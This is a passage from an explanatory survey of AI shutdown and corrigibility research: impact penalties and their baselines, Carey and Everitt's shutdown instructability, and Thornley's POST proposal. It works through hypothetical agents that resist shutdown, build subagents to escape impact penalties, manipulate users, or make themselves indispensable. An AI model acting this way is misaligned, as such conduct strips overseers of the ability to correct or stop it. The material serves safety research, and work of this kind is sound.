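| Attainable utility, all differences | Puts it back | Leaves it alone |

The version in the first row keeps the vase safe because the agent can always put it back on the belt, so nothing has become unreachable and there is no penalty to offset. But every row fails at least one test. Unreachability with γ = 1 passes both of these tests but fails the one with the box.

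The off-switch result depends on how the environment represents being switched off. Krakovna and colleagues note that it doesn't hold in a similar gridworld where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. They describe avoiding these particular errors as a bare minimum, and don't claim that their design choices solve the whole problem of side effects. Their best results across the sushi, vase and box environments came from relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise inaction baseline, plus relative reachability with γ = 1 and the inaction baseline. They have no stepwise results for the off switch, because the way they calculate that penalty assumes a deterministic environment.

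### What the stepwise baseline misses

The stepwise baseline removes offsetting because it penalizes the agent for each change only once, when the agent makes it. In the numerical example, taking the vase off the belt incurs a penalty of 0.3. The vase then stays safe if the agent does nothing, so leaving it there adds no penalty and the total is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Putting the vase back is a new change, which adds another penalty of 0.3 and lowers the total to 0.4. The agent therefore keeps the vase safe, as it did with every stepwise penalty in the experiments.

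But the baseline also includes the results of the agent's earlier mistakes. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later. By then, doing nothing in place of the agent's latest action wouldn't have saved the vase, so the vase is broken in the baseline too, and the agent never receives a penalty for it.

The usual repair is an *inaction rollout*. The designers simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing further, once from the actual state and once from the baseline, and compare the two futures. The vase breaks only in the future that starts from the actual state, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and his colleagues compare the futures at a single later step, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues include all later steps, with less weight on distant ones.

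Rollouts have their own flaw, which *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) illustrates with a jump. The simulated agent can take off but can't act afterwards, so it can't prepare to land, and the real agent is penalized for a fall it would avoid. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent actually plans to do next.

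### Wanted and unwanted offsetting

Krakovna later argued that offsetting is often good. Lindner and colleagues retell one of her examples, in which an agent must open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. Suppose the penalty for the broken vase is 0.5. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives this penalty when it opens the door, because the simulated agent never closes it. Closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty, so if closing it takes even a little effort, the agent leaves it open and the vase breaks. Under the inaction baseline, the agent would avoid the penalty by closing the door in time.

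The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the rescued vase back on the belt, but it also removes the incentive to close the door. Returning to the inaction baseline restores both. The safe vase and the open door differ only in their relation to the task, since the first is its goal and the second is a by-product of getting to the shop. Neither baseline includes information about this difference.

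Krakovna handles this in the task reward. She uses the inaction baseline, allows all offsetting, and rewards the agent for every step in which the task remains done. If the agent in the conveyor-belt example earned 1 for each of the five steps with the vase off the belt, keeping the vase safe would be worth 5 × (1 − 0.3) = 3.5, while putting it back after one step would be worth 0.7.

Lindner and colleagues have three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the finished task. Second, many tasks have no clear point at which they are done. Third, the agent now has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it keeps receiving reward after it finishes the task. In the example, an agent switched off after the first step gets 0.7 instead of 3.5. The fix for the vase problem thus reintroduces the incentive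 that utility indifference was meant to remove.

Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at a time and compares the whole plan with doing nothing for the same period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door behind it, but not to reverse something it did long ago. They think undoing old changes is more dangerous, because people may have made decisions that depend on them. The agent could still put the vase back on the belt within the planning period. Lindner and colleagues prefer to use a causal diagram to identify the consequences of reaching the goal and forbid the agent to undo those. This works only for tasks with a definite goal state, and somebody has to supply the diagram.

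### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines assume that an agent can safely do nothing, which is reasonable for a cleaning robot but not for a car on a winding road, which will crash whenever the driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the stepwise baseline therefore doesn't penalise an agent for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. With rollouts, the baseline can penalise the agent for turning the wheel at every bend, because staying on the road is very different from crashing. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

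Designers could replace "do nothing" with "follow the road", but they would need a different safe default for every task. Lindner and colleagues conclude that this problem has to be solved before anyone can use impact penalties for tasks that require continuous control.

The stepwise penalty can also make an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, Armstrong argues that an agent with this penalty may give up reward now to restrict what it can do later. Anyone who can offer it such restrictions can extract reward from it for nothing. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* traces the inconsistency to measures such as attainable utility, which depend on the best the agent *could* do if it changed its policy. It rejects the explanation that resetting the baseline at each step is the cause.

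### Changes that matter and changes that don't

Even with a perfect baseline, the designers would have to decide which changes count as large. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that discovers its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial compared with that shift.

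Lindner and colleagues give a more ordinary example, a chemical plant whose AI controller is penalized for every kilogram of waste. To put numbers on it, suppose one reaction makes 10 units of product and 5 kilograms of toxic waste, and another makes 10 units and 8 kilograms of oxygen. If the penalty is λ per kilogram, the toxic reaction is worth 10 − 5λ and the harmless one 10 − 8λ. The controller chooses the toxic reaction for any λ between 0 and 2 and shuts the plant down above 2, so no penalty weight makes it prefer the oxygen reaction. The same penalty would discourage the controller from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if doing so had no other downside.

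Reachability and attainable utility are less crude measures of impact than kilograms, because killing a person or poisoning a river usually closes off more options than producing some extra oxygen. They still measure the agent's options, which are only a rough guide to what people care about. Designers can choose the auxiliary goals to reflect human values, but then they are again trying to write those values down, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

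Chaotic systems also cause problems for impact penalties. Any movement can alter the weather months later, so a powerful agent with a good physics model would predict a huge impact from every action. It would then do nothing, unless the designers lowered the penalty's weight so far that the penalty no longer prevented real harm. Lindner and colleagues propose comparing probabilities instead of single predicted futures, since a step to the left may turn a sunny day next year into a rainy one without making rain more likely. In 2021 they knew of no concrete method that used this idea.

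The penalty weight is hard to set by experiment. A cautious designer would start with a high weight, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Suppose the agent is idle at weights above 1.9, behaves well between 1.7 and 1.9, and does harm below 1.7. A designer who starts at 3 and goes down in steps of 0.5 would find an idle agent at 2 and a harmful one at 1.5. Armstrong and Levinstein warned in an early paper on low-impact AI that the useful range can be very small.

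### A second agent

Armstrong showed in a series of posts in 2020 that an agent can often escape the penalty by building a *subagent*, a second agent that does the work for it. This works because the penalty refers to the first agent, whereas the subagents discussed earlier were a problem because they might ignore the shutdown button.

Armstrong's *Appendix* on how a subagent could get powerful describes a robot in a long corridor that earns a reward by reaching a blue button at the far end. If a robot steps on one of the glowing squares along the way, it can teleport anywhere from then on. The designers don't want the robot to become this powerful, so they add an attainable-utility penalty whose single auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting. The closer the robot is to a glowing square, the better it could do at this goal.

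Suppose the blue button is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and the penalty's weight is 100 (these numbers are also illustrative). When the robot is two moves from a glowing square, it is three moves from the red button, so its attainable utility is 0.9³ = 0.729. One move from a glowing square, its attainable utility is 0.9² = 0.81. Taking that step incurs a penalty of 100 × (0.81 − 0.729) = 8.1, far more than the blue button is worth. Moving further away also incurs a penalty, so the penalty works as intended and the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest glowing square.

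Now suppose there are spare parts beside the robot. With the stepwise baseline and no rollouts, it can do the following:

1. It builds a second robot without leaving its place. Its own quickest route to the red button is the same as before, so its attainable utility doesn't change and it pays nothing.
2. From then on, it does nothing. The baseline is the world in which it did nothing in its latest step, which is now the real world. The difference is zero.
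3. The second robot steps on a glowing square, teleports to the blue button and presses it.

The robot gains from this plan if walking to the blue button would take a few turns longer than building the subagent. If the robot itself must be on the button to get its reward, the subagent can carry it there.

The second step works for every deviation measure because two identical worlds have no difference to measure. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes that a subagent completely undermines all impact measures under the stepwise baseline. The subagent could gain any amount of power or break every vase while the penalty stayed at zero.

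A commenter under that post, apparently Krakovna, objects that the stepwise baseline should only be judged with rollouts, because without them it misses all delayed effects, with or without subagents. With rollouts, the penalty for building the subagent compares a future where the subagent is at work with one where it doesn't exist. Armstrong accepts that this makes a difference. He thinks rollouts turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent.

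That is true only if the simulated agent does nothing or does what the real agent will do. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong's most detailed account, considers rollouts in which the simulated agent follows some other policy. The real agent can then program its subagent to leave the auxiliary goal's value unchanged if it sees the agent follow that policy, and to act without restriction otherwise. The real agent never follows the policy, so the subagent is unrestricted even though it appears harmless in the simulation.

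### Why the inaction baseline gives partial protection

Under the inaction baseline, an agent that has built a subagent can't remove the penalty by doing nothing from then on, because the baseline is still a world in which nobody built one. Whether the penalty remains effective depends on what the measure refers to.

Some impact measures depend only on the state of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world by billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalizing the agent if any of them differs from what it would have been without the agent. This measure is nicknamed "twenty billion questions". The agent receives the same penalty whether it changes the air pressure in Dhaka itself or a subagent does.

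Attainable utility is what *the agent* could achieve. In the corridor, the first robot must not get closer to a glowing square, but the second can step on one. The penalty depends on how well the first robot could do if it switched to pursuing the red button. The second robot won't go to the red button or take the first robot there, so how well the first robot could do stays the same. Armstrong compares such a subagent to a rolling boulder. The boulder may pass right next to the red button, but it makes no sense to ask what would happen if it decided to turn.

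The agent has to give up some control for this to work. If it could order the subagent to take it to the red button at once, its attainable utility would rise sharply and it would incur the penalty. The subagent also can't go to the red button without a penalty if the auxiliary goal counts any robot there. In effect, a rule against becoming *able* to press the red button has turned into a rule against pressing it, so the subagent can still gain the power to teleport, which the designers wanted to prevent.

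Penalties on decreases in what the agent can reach are harder to evade through a subagent. Suppose the agent has the only pair of legs and must give them to its subagent. If the subagent doesn't take orders, the agent can no longer reach most places and is penalized. If it does take orders, the agent keeps its abilities and incurs no penalty. The agent is also penalized if the subagent permanently destroys things, because that reduces what the agent can reach.

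| What the penalty counts | Stepwise baseline, no rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to features of the world | Subagent removes it | Penalty remains |
| Losses in the agent's abilities | Subagent removes it | Penalty remains |
| Gains in the agent's abilities | Subagent removes it | Subagent mostly removes it |

The usual attainable utility penalty counts both gains and losses, so a subagent weakens only the part that counts gains. But limiting gains in power was much of the reason for using the penalty. Relative reachability aims mainly to keep states reachable, and under the inaction baseline it still keeps them reachable when there is a subagent.

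The agent doesn't strictly need a second machine to lower the penalty. Armstrong's general point is that when a penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, the agent can lower it by restricting itself. A robot that has to walk past the red button could first disable its ability to turn while walking. It could then go straight past, because it would no longer be able to press the button on the way. Building a subagent does the same thing more flexibly, since the agent can choose exactly which abilities to give up and leave the rest to the subagent.

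### Can designers close the gap?

The reply, apparently by Krakovna, argues that the gap is limited because designers can choose auxiliary goals that any subagent would achieve. One such goal would reward reaching any state other than the one before the agent builds the subagent. If the agent does nothing, the world stays as it is and the goal is never achieved, whereas building a subagent changes the world, so the penalty applies.

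Armstrong answered that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which he thinks nobody can give. The reply was that the designers only need to recognise the starting state. That seems right, but Armstrong's other objection is harder to meet. Any useful action causes some penalty, so the designers have to set the penalty's weight low enough for the agent to do its job. Building a subagent is then worthwhile for the agent if it incurs a smaller total penalty than the safe ways of doing the job. The agent may incur a penalty only once, when it builds the subagent, and a capable subagent can control the auxiliary goals very precisely to keep that penalty small.

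The two sides agree more than they appear to in the exchange. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the subagent's effects on the auxiliary goals, but not for power that the subagent holds without using it on any of those goals. The designers could add more goals, but then the measure would become more like the twenty billion questions, and they would have to know in advance which uses of power to look for.

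Turner accepted the argument against his own measure. In a comment on the *Appendix*, he wrote that an agent can make the formal measurement of its power stop matching its actual power, and he called this the main open challenge in impact measurement. He was optimistic about solving it because he thought an agent's own power should have a clean definition that doesn't depend on human values.

He later proposed using the agent's own reward as the only auxiliary goal, which penalizes the agent for becoming much better at its own task than it would be if it did nothing. A subagent that pursues the same reward makes the agent better at its task, and so increases the penalty. But this version no longer protects the vase in the room, because breaking it doesn't make the agent better at carrying boxes and so adds no penalty.

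## Shutdown instructability, a definition that guarantees benefit

Utility indifference, the off-switch game and impact penalties each start from a mechanism, and in each case the proofs cover less than people wanted. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt instead start from the guarantee they want, that the agent benefits its user or at least does no net harm, and look for a definition of good shutdown behaviour strong enough to imply it. Their definition, *shutdown instructability*, has three conditions.

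In their model, the agent first does something that may influence the user. The user then requests shutdown (H = 0) or lets the agent continue (H = 1), and the agent decides how to respond. S = 0 means the agent and any subagents have shut down. The model also includes the user's own utility U, which is absent from Soares and colleagues' model. A policy is *beneficial* if E[U] ≥ 0, where 0 is neutral.

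### Three conditions

*Obedience* means that the agent is certain to shut down if someone asks it to:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

Since S covers subagents, an agent can't meet the definition by stopping itself and leaving a copy running. As in causal indifference, do(H = 0) sets the request from outside, so the condition also covers requests that the user would never make. An agent therefore can't meet it by planning to disobey and then making sure that nobody asks it to shut down.

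*Vigilance* concerns the user's decision. Let *i* be everything the user knows when making it, and let U_stop be the utility they would get if the agent shut down. A vigilant user requests shutdown whenever the agent's actual policy is worse for them than stopping:

if E[U | i] < E[U_stop | i], then H = 0

The agent must ensure with probability 1 that the user is vigilant. An agent that avoids shutdown by deceiving the user or hiding information fails this condition. The user may also request shutdown when there is no need.

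*Caution* means that shutting the agent down does no harm on average:

E[U_stop] ≥ 0

The caution condition rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable. Suppose an assistant moves a company's accounts into a format that only it can read. The owner now loses 2 units by keeping the assistant and would lose 5 by shutting it down. A well-informed owner won't ask it to stop, and it would obey if they did, so obedience and vigilance both hold even though the owner loses 2. The assistant fails the caution condition because shutdown is worth −5 to the owner.

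Carey and Everitt describe a cautious agent as one that people can "always" shut down without disutility, but their formula requires this only on average. Suppose the assistant locks up the accounts half the time, and otherwise does the owner a lasting favour worth 5 units, which shutdown wouldn't undo. Shutdown is then worth 0 on average, so the assistant counts as cautious. The owner gains 1.5 units on average, but half the time they can't shut the assistant down without a loss.

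### Why the conditions guarantee benefit

The proof sorts the situations *i* in which the user might have to decide into two groups:

- In some situations, stopping is better for the user than the agent's policy. Vigilance ensures that the user requests shutdown, and obedience ensures that the agent complies. The user therefore gets exactly what shutdown would give them.
- In all other situations, the agent's policy is at least as good for the user as stopping.

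The user never does worse than under shutdown, whichever group the situation belongs to. What the user knows when deciding doesn't depend on whether the agent later shuts down, so it is legitimate to average over all the situations:

E[U] ≥ E[U_stop] ≥ 0

The second inequality is caution. (Strictly speaking, an agent that meets the conditions never produces a situation in the first group, because a policy that is certain to stop can't be worse than stopping. The inequality holds either way.)

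The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works, so the agent doesn't have to maximise expected utility and testers don't need access to its internals. By contrast, the desiderata of Soares and colleagues concern incentives, and their informal definition forbids even an *attempt* to manipulate. An agent that tried to deceive its user but always failed could still be shutdown instructable. Shutdown instructability applies only to a particular agent with a particular user, since the same behaviour might leave one person vigilant and mislead another.

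A useless agent can also meet all three conditions, for example by persuading every user to switch it off at once, if shutdown does no harm.

### The chatbot that does the opposite

Carey and Everitt illustrate the definition with a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Half of its users value the conversation and gain 1 unit if it continues, while the other half lose 1 unit. If the chatbot stops, everyone gets 0. Users ask for what they want unless the chatbot manipulates them, in which case they ask for the opposite.

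The chatbot also chooses whether to obey, which gives it four simple policies. Carey and Everitt discuss the top and bottom rows of this table, and the other two follow from their equations:

| Policy | Average utility | Obedient? | Ensures vigilance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave users alone and obey | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulate users and obey | −1/2 | Yes | No |
| Leave users alone and do the opposite | −1/2 | No | Yes |
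| Manipulate users and do the opposite | 1/2 | No | Yes |

All four policies are cautious, because shutdown is worth 0 to everyone. Only the top row meets all three conditions.

The users in the bottom row still count as vigilant even though the chatbot reverses their requests, because vigilance compares shutdown with what the agent will actually do. Users who want to stop ask the chatbot to continue, but it stops instead, so not asking it to stop does them no harm.

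The policy in the bottom row also meets a weaker definition, *shutdown alignment*, which requires only that the agent stop when it should:

if E[U | i] < E[U_stop | i], then P(S = 0 | i) = 1

The definition of shutdown alignment does not include a shutdown request, so an agent can satisfy it by inferring what the user wants from earlier conversations or other data. This is useful when nobody can supervise the agent constantly. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, and shutdown alignment combined with caution also guarantees benefit, by nearly the same proof.

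In some circumstances, an agent can be shutdown aligned only by letting the user make an accurate request and then following it. Carey and Everitt prove this for a cautious agent that controls its own shutdown, sometimes keeps running, and can't rule out from its observations that the user would be better off if it stopped. The last condition is the kind of uncertainty that makes the robot in the off-switch game wait for the human's decision. The manipulative chatbot has no such uncertainty, because it can infer what each user wants from the reversed request.

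Suppose the users change and want only for the chatbot to do as they ask. They gain 1 unit if it obeys and lose 1 if it doesn't. (The formula printed in the paper is unclear, but these values give both of the paper's results.) The chatbot still manipulates them and does the opposite of what they ask, so it scores −1 every time. It would score 1 by obeying, and an average of 0 by shutting down, since only half of its users ask it to stop.

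### What happens if the user's values change

The change of values is a test for *non-obstruction*, which Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 as an underlying reason for wanting corrigible agents. An agent is non-obstructive for a range of possible changes in the user's values and resulting behavior if, after each change, the user would do at least as well with the agent as with shutdown. Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction.

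Carey and Everitt confirm part of this conjecture. They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if users who were vigilant before the change are still vigilant after it.

One direction of the proof reuses the earlier argument. Vigilance still holds after the change by assumption, and obedience still holds because it covers every request, whatever the user's reasons for making it. The user therefore still does at least as well as with shutdown.

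For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take an agent that falls short of the definition and construct a user whom it would harm. If the agent disobeys one request in a million, they imagine a user so averse to being disobeyed that each instance loses them 10 million units of utility. That user's expected loss is 10 units per request, which can outweigh anything the agent does for them. A similar construction works against an agent that occasionally allows vigilance to lapse. The definition requires probability 1 because any flaw, however rare, would harm some possible user.

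The theorem does not cover users who pay less attention after their values change, because such a change doesn't preserve vigilance. Someone who grows fond of a chatbot and stops checking what it does could be such a user. The theorem also doesn't involve caution. The assistant that locked up the company's accounts is non-obstructive, since keeping it is always better than shutting it down.

### What the designer would have to know

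Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that meets this definition. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected task reward R, subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. If any policy satisfies all three constraints, the algorithm finds a shutdown instructable one. Neither form of indifference guarantees this without strong assumptions, and neither does CIRL.

An algorithm can't apply the vigilance and caution constraints without U, the user's true utility function. Designers who had U could build an agent that maximised it, which would make shutdown requests much less useful. Carey and Everitt point this out, and they don't regard an algorithm that needs the correct utility function as a satisfactory solution, because corrigibility was supposed to protect people from mistakes in that function. If the designers put a mistaken U into the constraints, the agent would be vigilant and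 cautious only as measured by that mistaken function.

Nayebi makes the same objection, that the framework assumes access to an explicit human utility baseline. His own assistant doesn't need a formula for U to decide whether to wait, because its strongest preference is always to wait. But his proof that the assistant benefits people still assumes a vigilant human, and its last step is Carey and Everitt's theorem. Carey's doctoral thesis also summarizes the original result as requiring the overseer to be vigilant and the AI system to be obedient and cautious.

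The requirement of certainty is also hard to relax without knowing roughly how much harm, as measured by U, a rare lapse could do. Suppose the chatbot leaves its users alone and obeys, but 1 per cent of those who want to stop forget to say so. If continuing lowers each one's utility by 1 unit, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.495. If the loss is 1,000 units each, the average falls to 0.5 − 5 = −4.5.

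Nayebi's analysis of learned objectives bounds the probability that his assistant bypasses the human, switches itself off, lies or has more impact than necessary. The bound shrinks in proportion as the errors in the assistant's learned objectives and planning shrink, but it doesn't cover failures by the person supervising the assistant.

Even a designer who could meet all three conditions might not get everything people mean by corrigibility. The theorem guarantees only a net benefit, and Carey and Everitt concede that a shutdown instructable agent may influence people's moods, preferences or instructions about matters other than shutdown, provided it does enough good to compensate. In their example, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. If the cure is worth 100 units and the manipulation does 30 units of harm, the net benefit is 70, so a vigilant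 user has no reason to stop the agent. The agent might even manipulate people into being vigilant. Soares and colleagues would not call such an agent corrigible.

### Can anyone check safety without knowing human values?

Obedience doesn't refer to U, but a safety test made only of such conditions, which look at behaviour and ignore the user's values, can't guarantee benefit for every user. If an agent that passes ever keeps running, we can describe a user who hates what it then does but fails to object, and who would have been better off if it had shut down. So only agents that always shut down are guaranteed to be at least as good as shutdown for every user.

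A useful agent therefore needs a test that accounts for the user's values, or a user who reliably acts on them. The only way to ensure vigilance without knowing U is for the user to request shutdown every time, but an obedient chatbot would then be worth 0 to its users instead of 1/2. Better information about the agent's plans lets users stay vigilant while requesting shutdown less often, but confirming that they have requested it often enough requires knowing when stopping was better.

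*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker definition, which counts an agent as not resisting shutdown if it eventually reaches a shutdown state. An agent can meet this definition even if it resists for a time or improperly influences the decision before shutting down. The paper describes shutdown instructability as stronger and more nuanced. The paper's own definition can cover caution if only harmless shutdowns count as safe, but then someone has to judge which shutdowns are harmless.

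Even obedience requires a definition of shutdown. Carey and Everitt note that cutting the power could be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and ineffective if it has passed its work to other agents. Ideally, they write, the agent would stop influencing the world and "responsibly return control back to the user". What counts as responsible depends partly on what people value. Similarly, Thorstad states the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances because the desirable shutdown behaviour may differ between them.

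Carey and Everitt propose looking for approximations that don't require full knowledge of the user's values. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the user, or developers could train the agent to explain its plan's consequences. Indifference methods might remove incentives to lie, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, might detect lies. For caution, they suggest impact penalties such as attainable utility preservation.

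Users could also help to measure vigilance without writing down a utility function. Designers might show them a full record of what the agent did and ask whether they would have stopped it. Their answers would give an estimated error rate, which would be reliable only if the agent hadn't also influenced their later judgement.

These approximations are meant to produce vigilance and caution but don't guarantee either. An indifferent agent can impair the user's judgement as a side effect, and an agent with an attainable-utility penalty can pass power to a subagent. Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short in some cases, because ensuring vigilance with probability 1 is a strict requirement. They leave it to future work to determine when such methods are close enough to be safe in practice.

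## Incomplete preferences, ranked objectives and disputes over the target

An agent with an ordinary utility function can rank any two outcomes by comparing their utilities. Utility indifference and impact penalties change those utilities, but the agent still has a full ranking, as it does in the off-switch game. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that leave some outcomes unranked, so they have no preference between a short run and a long one. Nayebi instead ranks five separate objectives, with deference to people at the top and usefulness at the bottom.

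### Why a full ranking causes trouble

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, had earlier proved three theorems about agents that can influence their own shutdown. Such an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. When six conditions hold, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. Most of the conditions, such as thinking at least one step ahead and preferring better odds of an outcome it likes, are hard to give up in a useful agent.

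One condition is easier to question, namely that the agent has no aversion to tampering with the button in itself. Designers could train an aversion into it, but Thornley doubts that the training would be reliable, because an agent trained not to block people's access to the button might still build a decoy button.

An agent with no preference about the press is safer, but a full ranking of options leaves little room for that. An agent's preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. A small improvement to either option ends exact indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes that each hold three dollars will prefer whichever one gets a fourth.

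Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find between zero and five of them before either an early shutdown (a short run) or a late one (a long run). That makes 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer when the runs are equally long. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must then prefer a long run with three facts to that short run. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a reason to influence the shutdown button.

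Thornley's last theorem shows that the effort of tampering with the button will often not deter a patient agent. Suppose an agent would rather find no facts today and 101 tomorrow than 50 today and none tomorrow. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down right after finding 50 facts and idling for a day before shutting down. Then it would give up all 50 of today's facts to stay on and find 101 tomorrow. Patience is part of what makes an agent useful, but the more patient the agent is, the more it will give up to stay on.

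Thorstad accepts the proofs but questions how much they show about an agent that people have *asked* to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. An AI system might likewise prefer to keep running but stop when urgently asked to, either because it concludes that continuing would be disastrous or because it prefers not to defy people. He argues that anyone who predicts catastrophic resistance has to assume that the agent badly misunderstands human preferences or cares little about them. Like his other objections, this one counts against forecasts of resistance, not against the search for a guarantee.

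### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley's solution is to give up completeness. An agent has a *preferential gap* between two options if it has no preference between them and some small improvement to one of them doesn't create a preference. For example, many people have no preference between a career as an accountant and one as a clown, and a slightly higher salary for the accountant wouldn't give them one.

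A *trajectory* is everything that the agent does and that happens to it, and its length is the time until someone presses the shutdown button. Thornley's criterion is *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST:

- The agent may prefer one trajectory to another if the press comes at the same time in both.
- It has a preferential gap between any two trajectories in which the press comes at different times.

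A money-making agent that meets POST prefers making three dollars before a Monday shutdown to making two. It has no preference between making two dollars before a Monday shutdown and making three million dollars before a Friday shutdown. It will still look before crossing a road, because being hit by a car doesn't press the shutdown button and so doesn't change the length of the trajectory.

POST compares definite outcomes, while most real choices involve odds. An earlier version of the proposal therefore added a principle called *Timestep Dominance*. It requires the agent to prefer option X to option Y if X has at least as much expected utility given shutdown at every possible time, and more given shutdown at some time. In Thornley's example, the agent can leave its button alone or use up some of its earnings to block it:

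| | Leave | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Utility given early shutdown | 1 | 0 |
| Utility given late shutdown | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of early shutdown | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary expected utility | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises ordinary expected utility blocks the button. But leaving the button alone is better by 1 unit whether shutdown comes early or late, so an agent that follows Timestep Dominance leaves it alone.

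In the 2025 paper, Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply *Neutrality+*, under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. If the agent gave early and late shutdown equal weight, Leave would score 2 and Block would score 1. The gap is also 1 under any other fixed weights.

The formal criterion thus ensures that the agent never gives anything up merely to change when shutdown happens. To conclude that the agent won't resist shutdown, Thornley also needs the claim that resistance always uses up something the agent could have used for its goal, such as time, energy or computing power. This is plausible for a capable agent with plenty to do. If some way of blocking the button used up nothing, the two options would be equally good at every length and the agent would have no reason to leave the button alone.

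POST is also meant to be easy to train. Designers would lower an agent's reward when it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) try this method on reinforcement-learning agents and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

### Objections to POST

An agent that ignores the odds of shutdown will sometimes act recklessly. Suppose it can earn 1 unit today by working or 2 by stealing, and that stealing will very probably get it shut down tomorrow. Either way, it earns 1 unit for each later day it survives. For any given shutdown date, stealing earns 1 unit more than working, so the agent steals.

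Thornley accepts this and argues that it is unavoidable. The same payoffs arise when an agent expects an imminent shutdown and can earn 2 units by working, or 1 unit if it spends part of the day disabling the button. An agent that looks only at its earnings over time must treat the two cases alike, so if it leaves the button alone in this case, it steals in the first.

He adds that people can shut the thief down and retrain it to care about not stealing. That is a good answer for a stolen purse, but it doesn't help much if the reckless act is irreversible, because an agent that does permanent damage and then lets people switch it off still fully meets the criterion.

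Timestep Dominance, like indifference methods, also covers only attempts to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, so an agent could still block the button as a side effect. Thornley imagines a money-making agent that builds a lemonade stand on top of the button because that is the best spot for customers. He hopes that designers can prevent this, since the agent isn't working against them.

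The arm that presses the button after an unlucky coin toss is also a problem. Watching the toss gives the agent 5 units whether or not the button is pressed, while the arm gives it 0 if the button is pressed and 10 if it isn't. Neither option dominates, so an agent with Neutrality+ that puts more weight on the case without a press would build the arm. Thornley replies that the agent won't give up anything to do such things covertly, so people will probably notice. This may not hold here, because if people would remove an arm they could see, hiding it would protect something that raises the agent's score.

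Thornley gives a similar reply about subagents, conceding that POST alone guarantees nothing about them, because the agent will build them if doing so looks good enough given each possible trajectory length. But the easiest subagent to make is an exact copy, which would also satisfy POST. To make one that resists shutdown, the agent would have to change the copy's parameters without damaging its abilities, and it would then face its own alignment problem.

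Another objection is that the gaps may not last. An agent could trade a long run worth 2 units for a short run, since it has no preference between them, and then trade the short run for a long run worth 1. It would end up with something it considers worse than what it started with. Thornley and his collaborator Sami Petersen argue that an agent can avoid such losses by following a policy such as never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. But such an agent acts as though it were filling in its gaps, and after enough varied choices it behaves like an agent with complete preferences. Thornley lists the problem as unsolved. He suggests that the agent would have no reason to spend resources on filling its gaps deliberately, because this would not improve its results at any given run length.

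Thorstad's main complaint is that POST makes agents less useful. He compares a POST agent to someone who reasons that they will either go to jail for not paying their taxes or they won't, and that in both cases they would be richer for not having paid. This reasoning leaves out that paying makes jail less likely. Suppose an agent can choose between a short game, where it collects 1 coin, and a long one, where it collects 100. A POST agent that picks at random averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always picks the long game and gets 100. Thorstad calls the difference a safety tax and thinks people may be accepting it to prevent a problem they have misdiagnosed.

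POST does limit these agents, but it doesn't make them short-sighted in general. Offered 1 unit now or 10 units a day starting tomorrow, a POST agent can still choose to invest, because neither option is better at every trajectory length. It can't, however, prefer a longer trajectory for the extra units. Under the conditions of Thornley's theorems, an agent with that preference would also have a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button.

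### A proof against single rewards

*Non-Archimedean* utilities, another departure from the standard framework, rank goods so strictly that no amount of a lower one makes up for the loss of a higher one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe AI needs both incomplete preferences and utilities of this kind. Nayebi's design aims for such a strict ranking.

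He first proves that no single reward function can meet all five desiderata of Soares and colleagues across a certain class of environments, if the agent maximises its discounted total. These environments have three features:

- One action, OFF, shuts the agent down for good, with a reward of 0 from then on.
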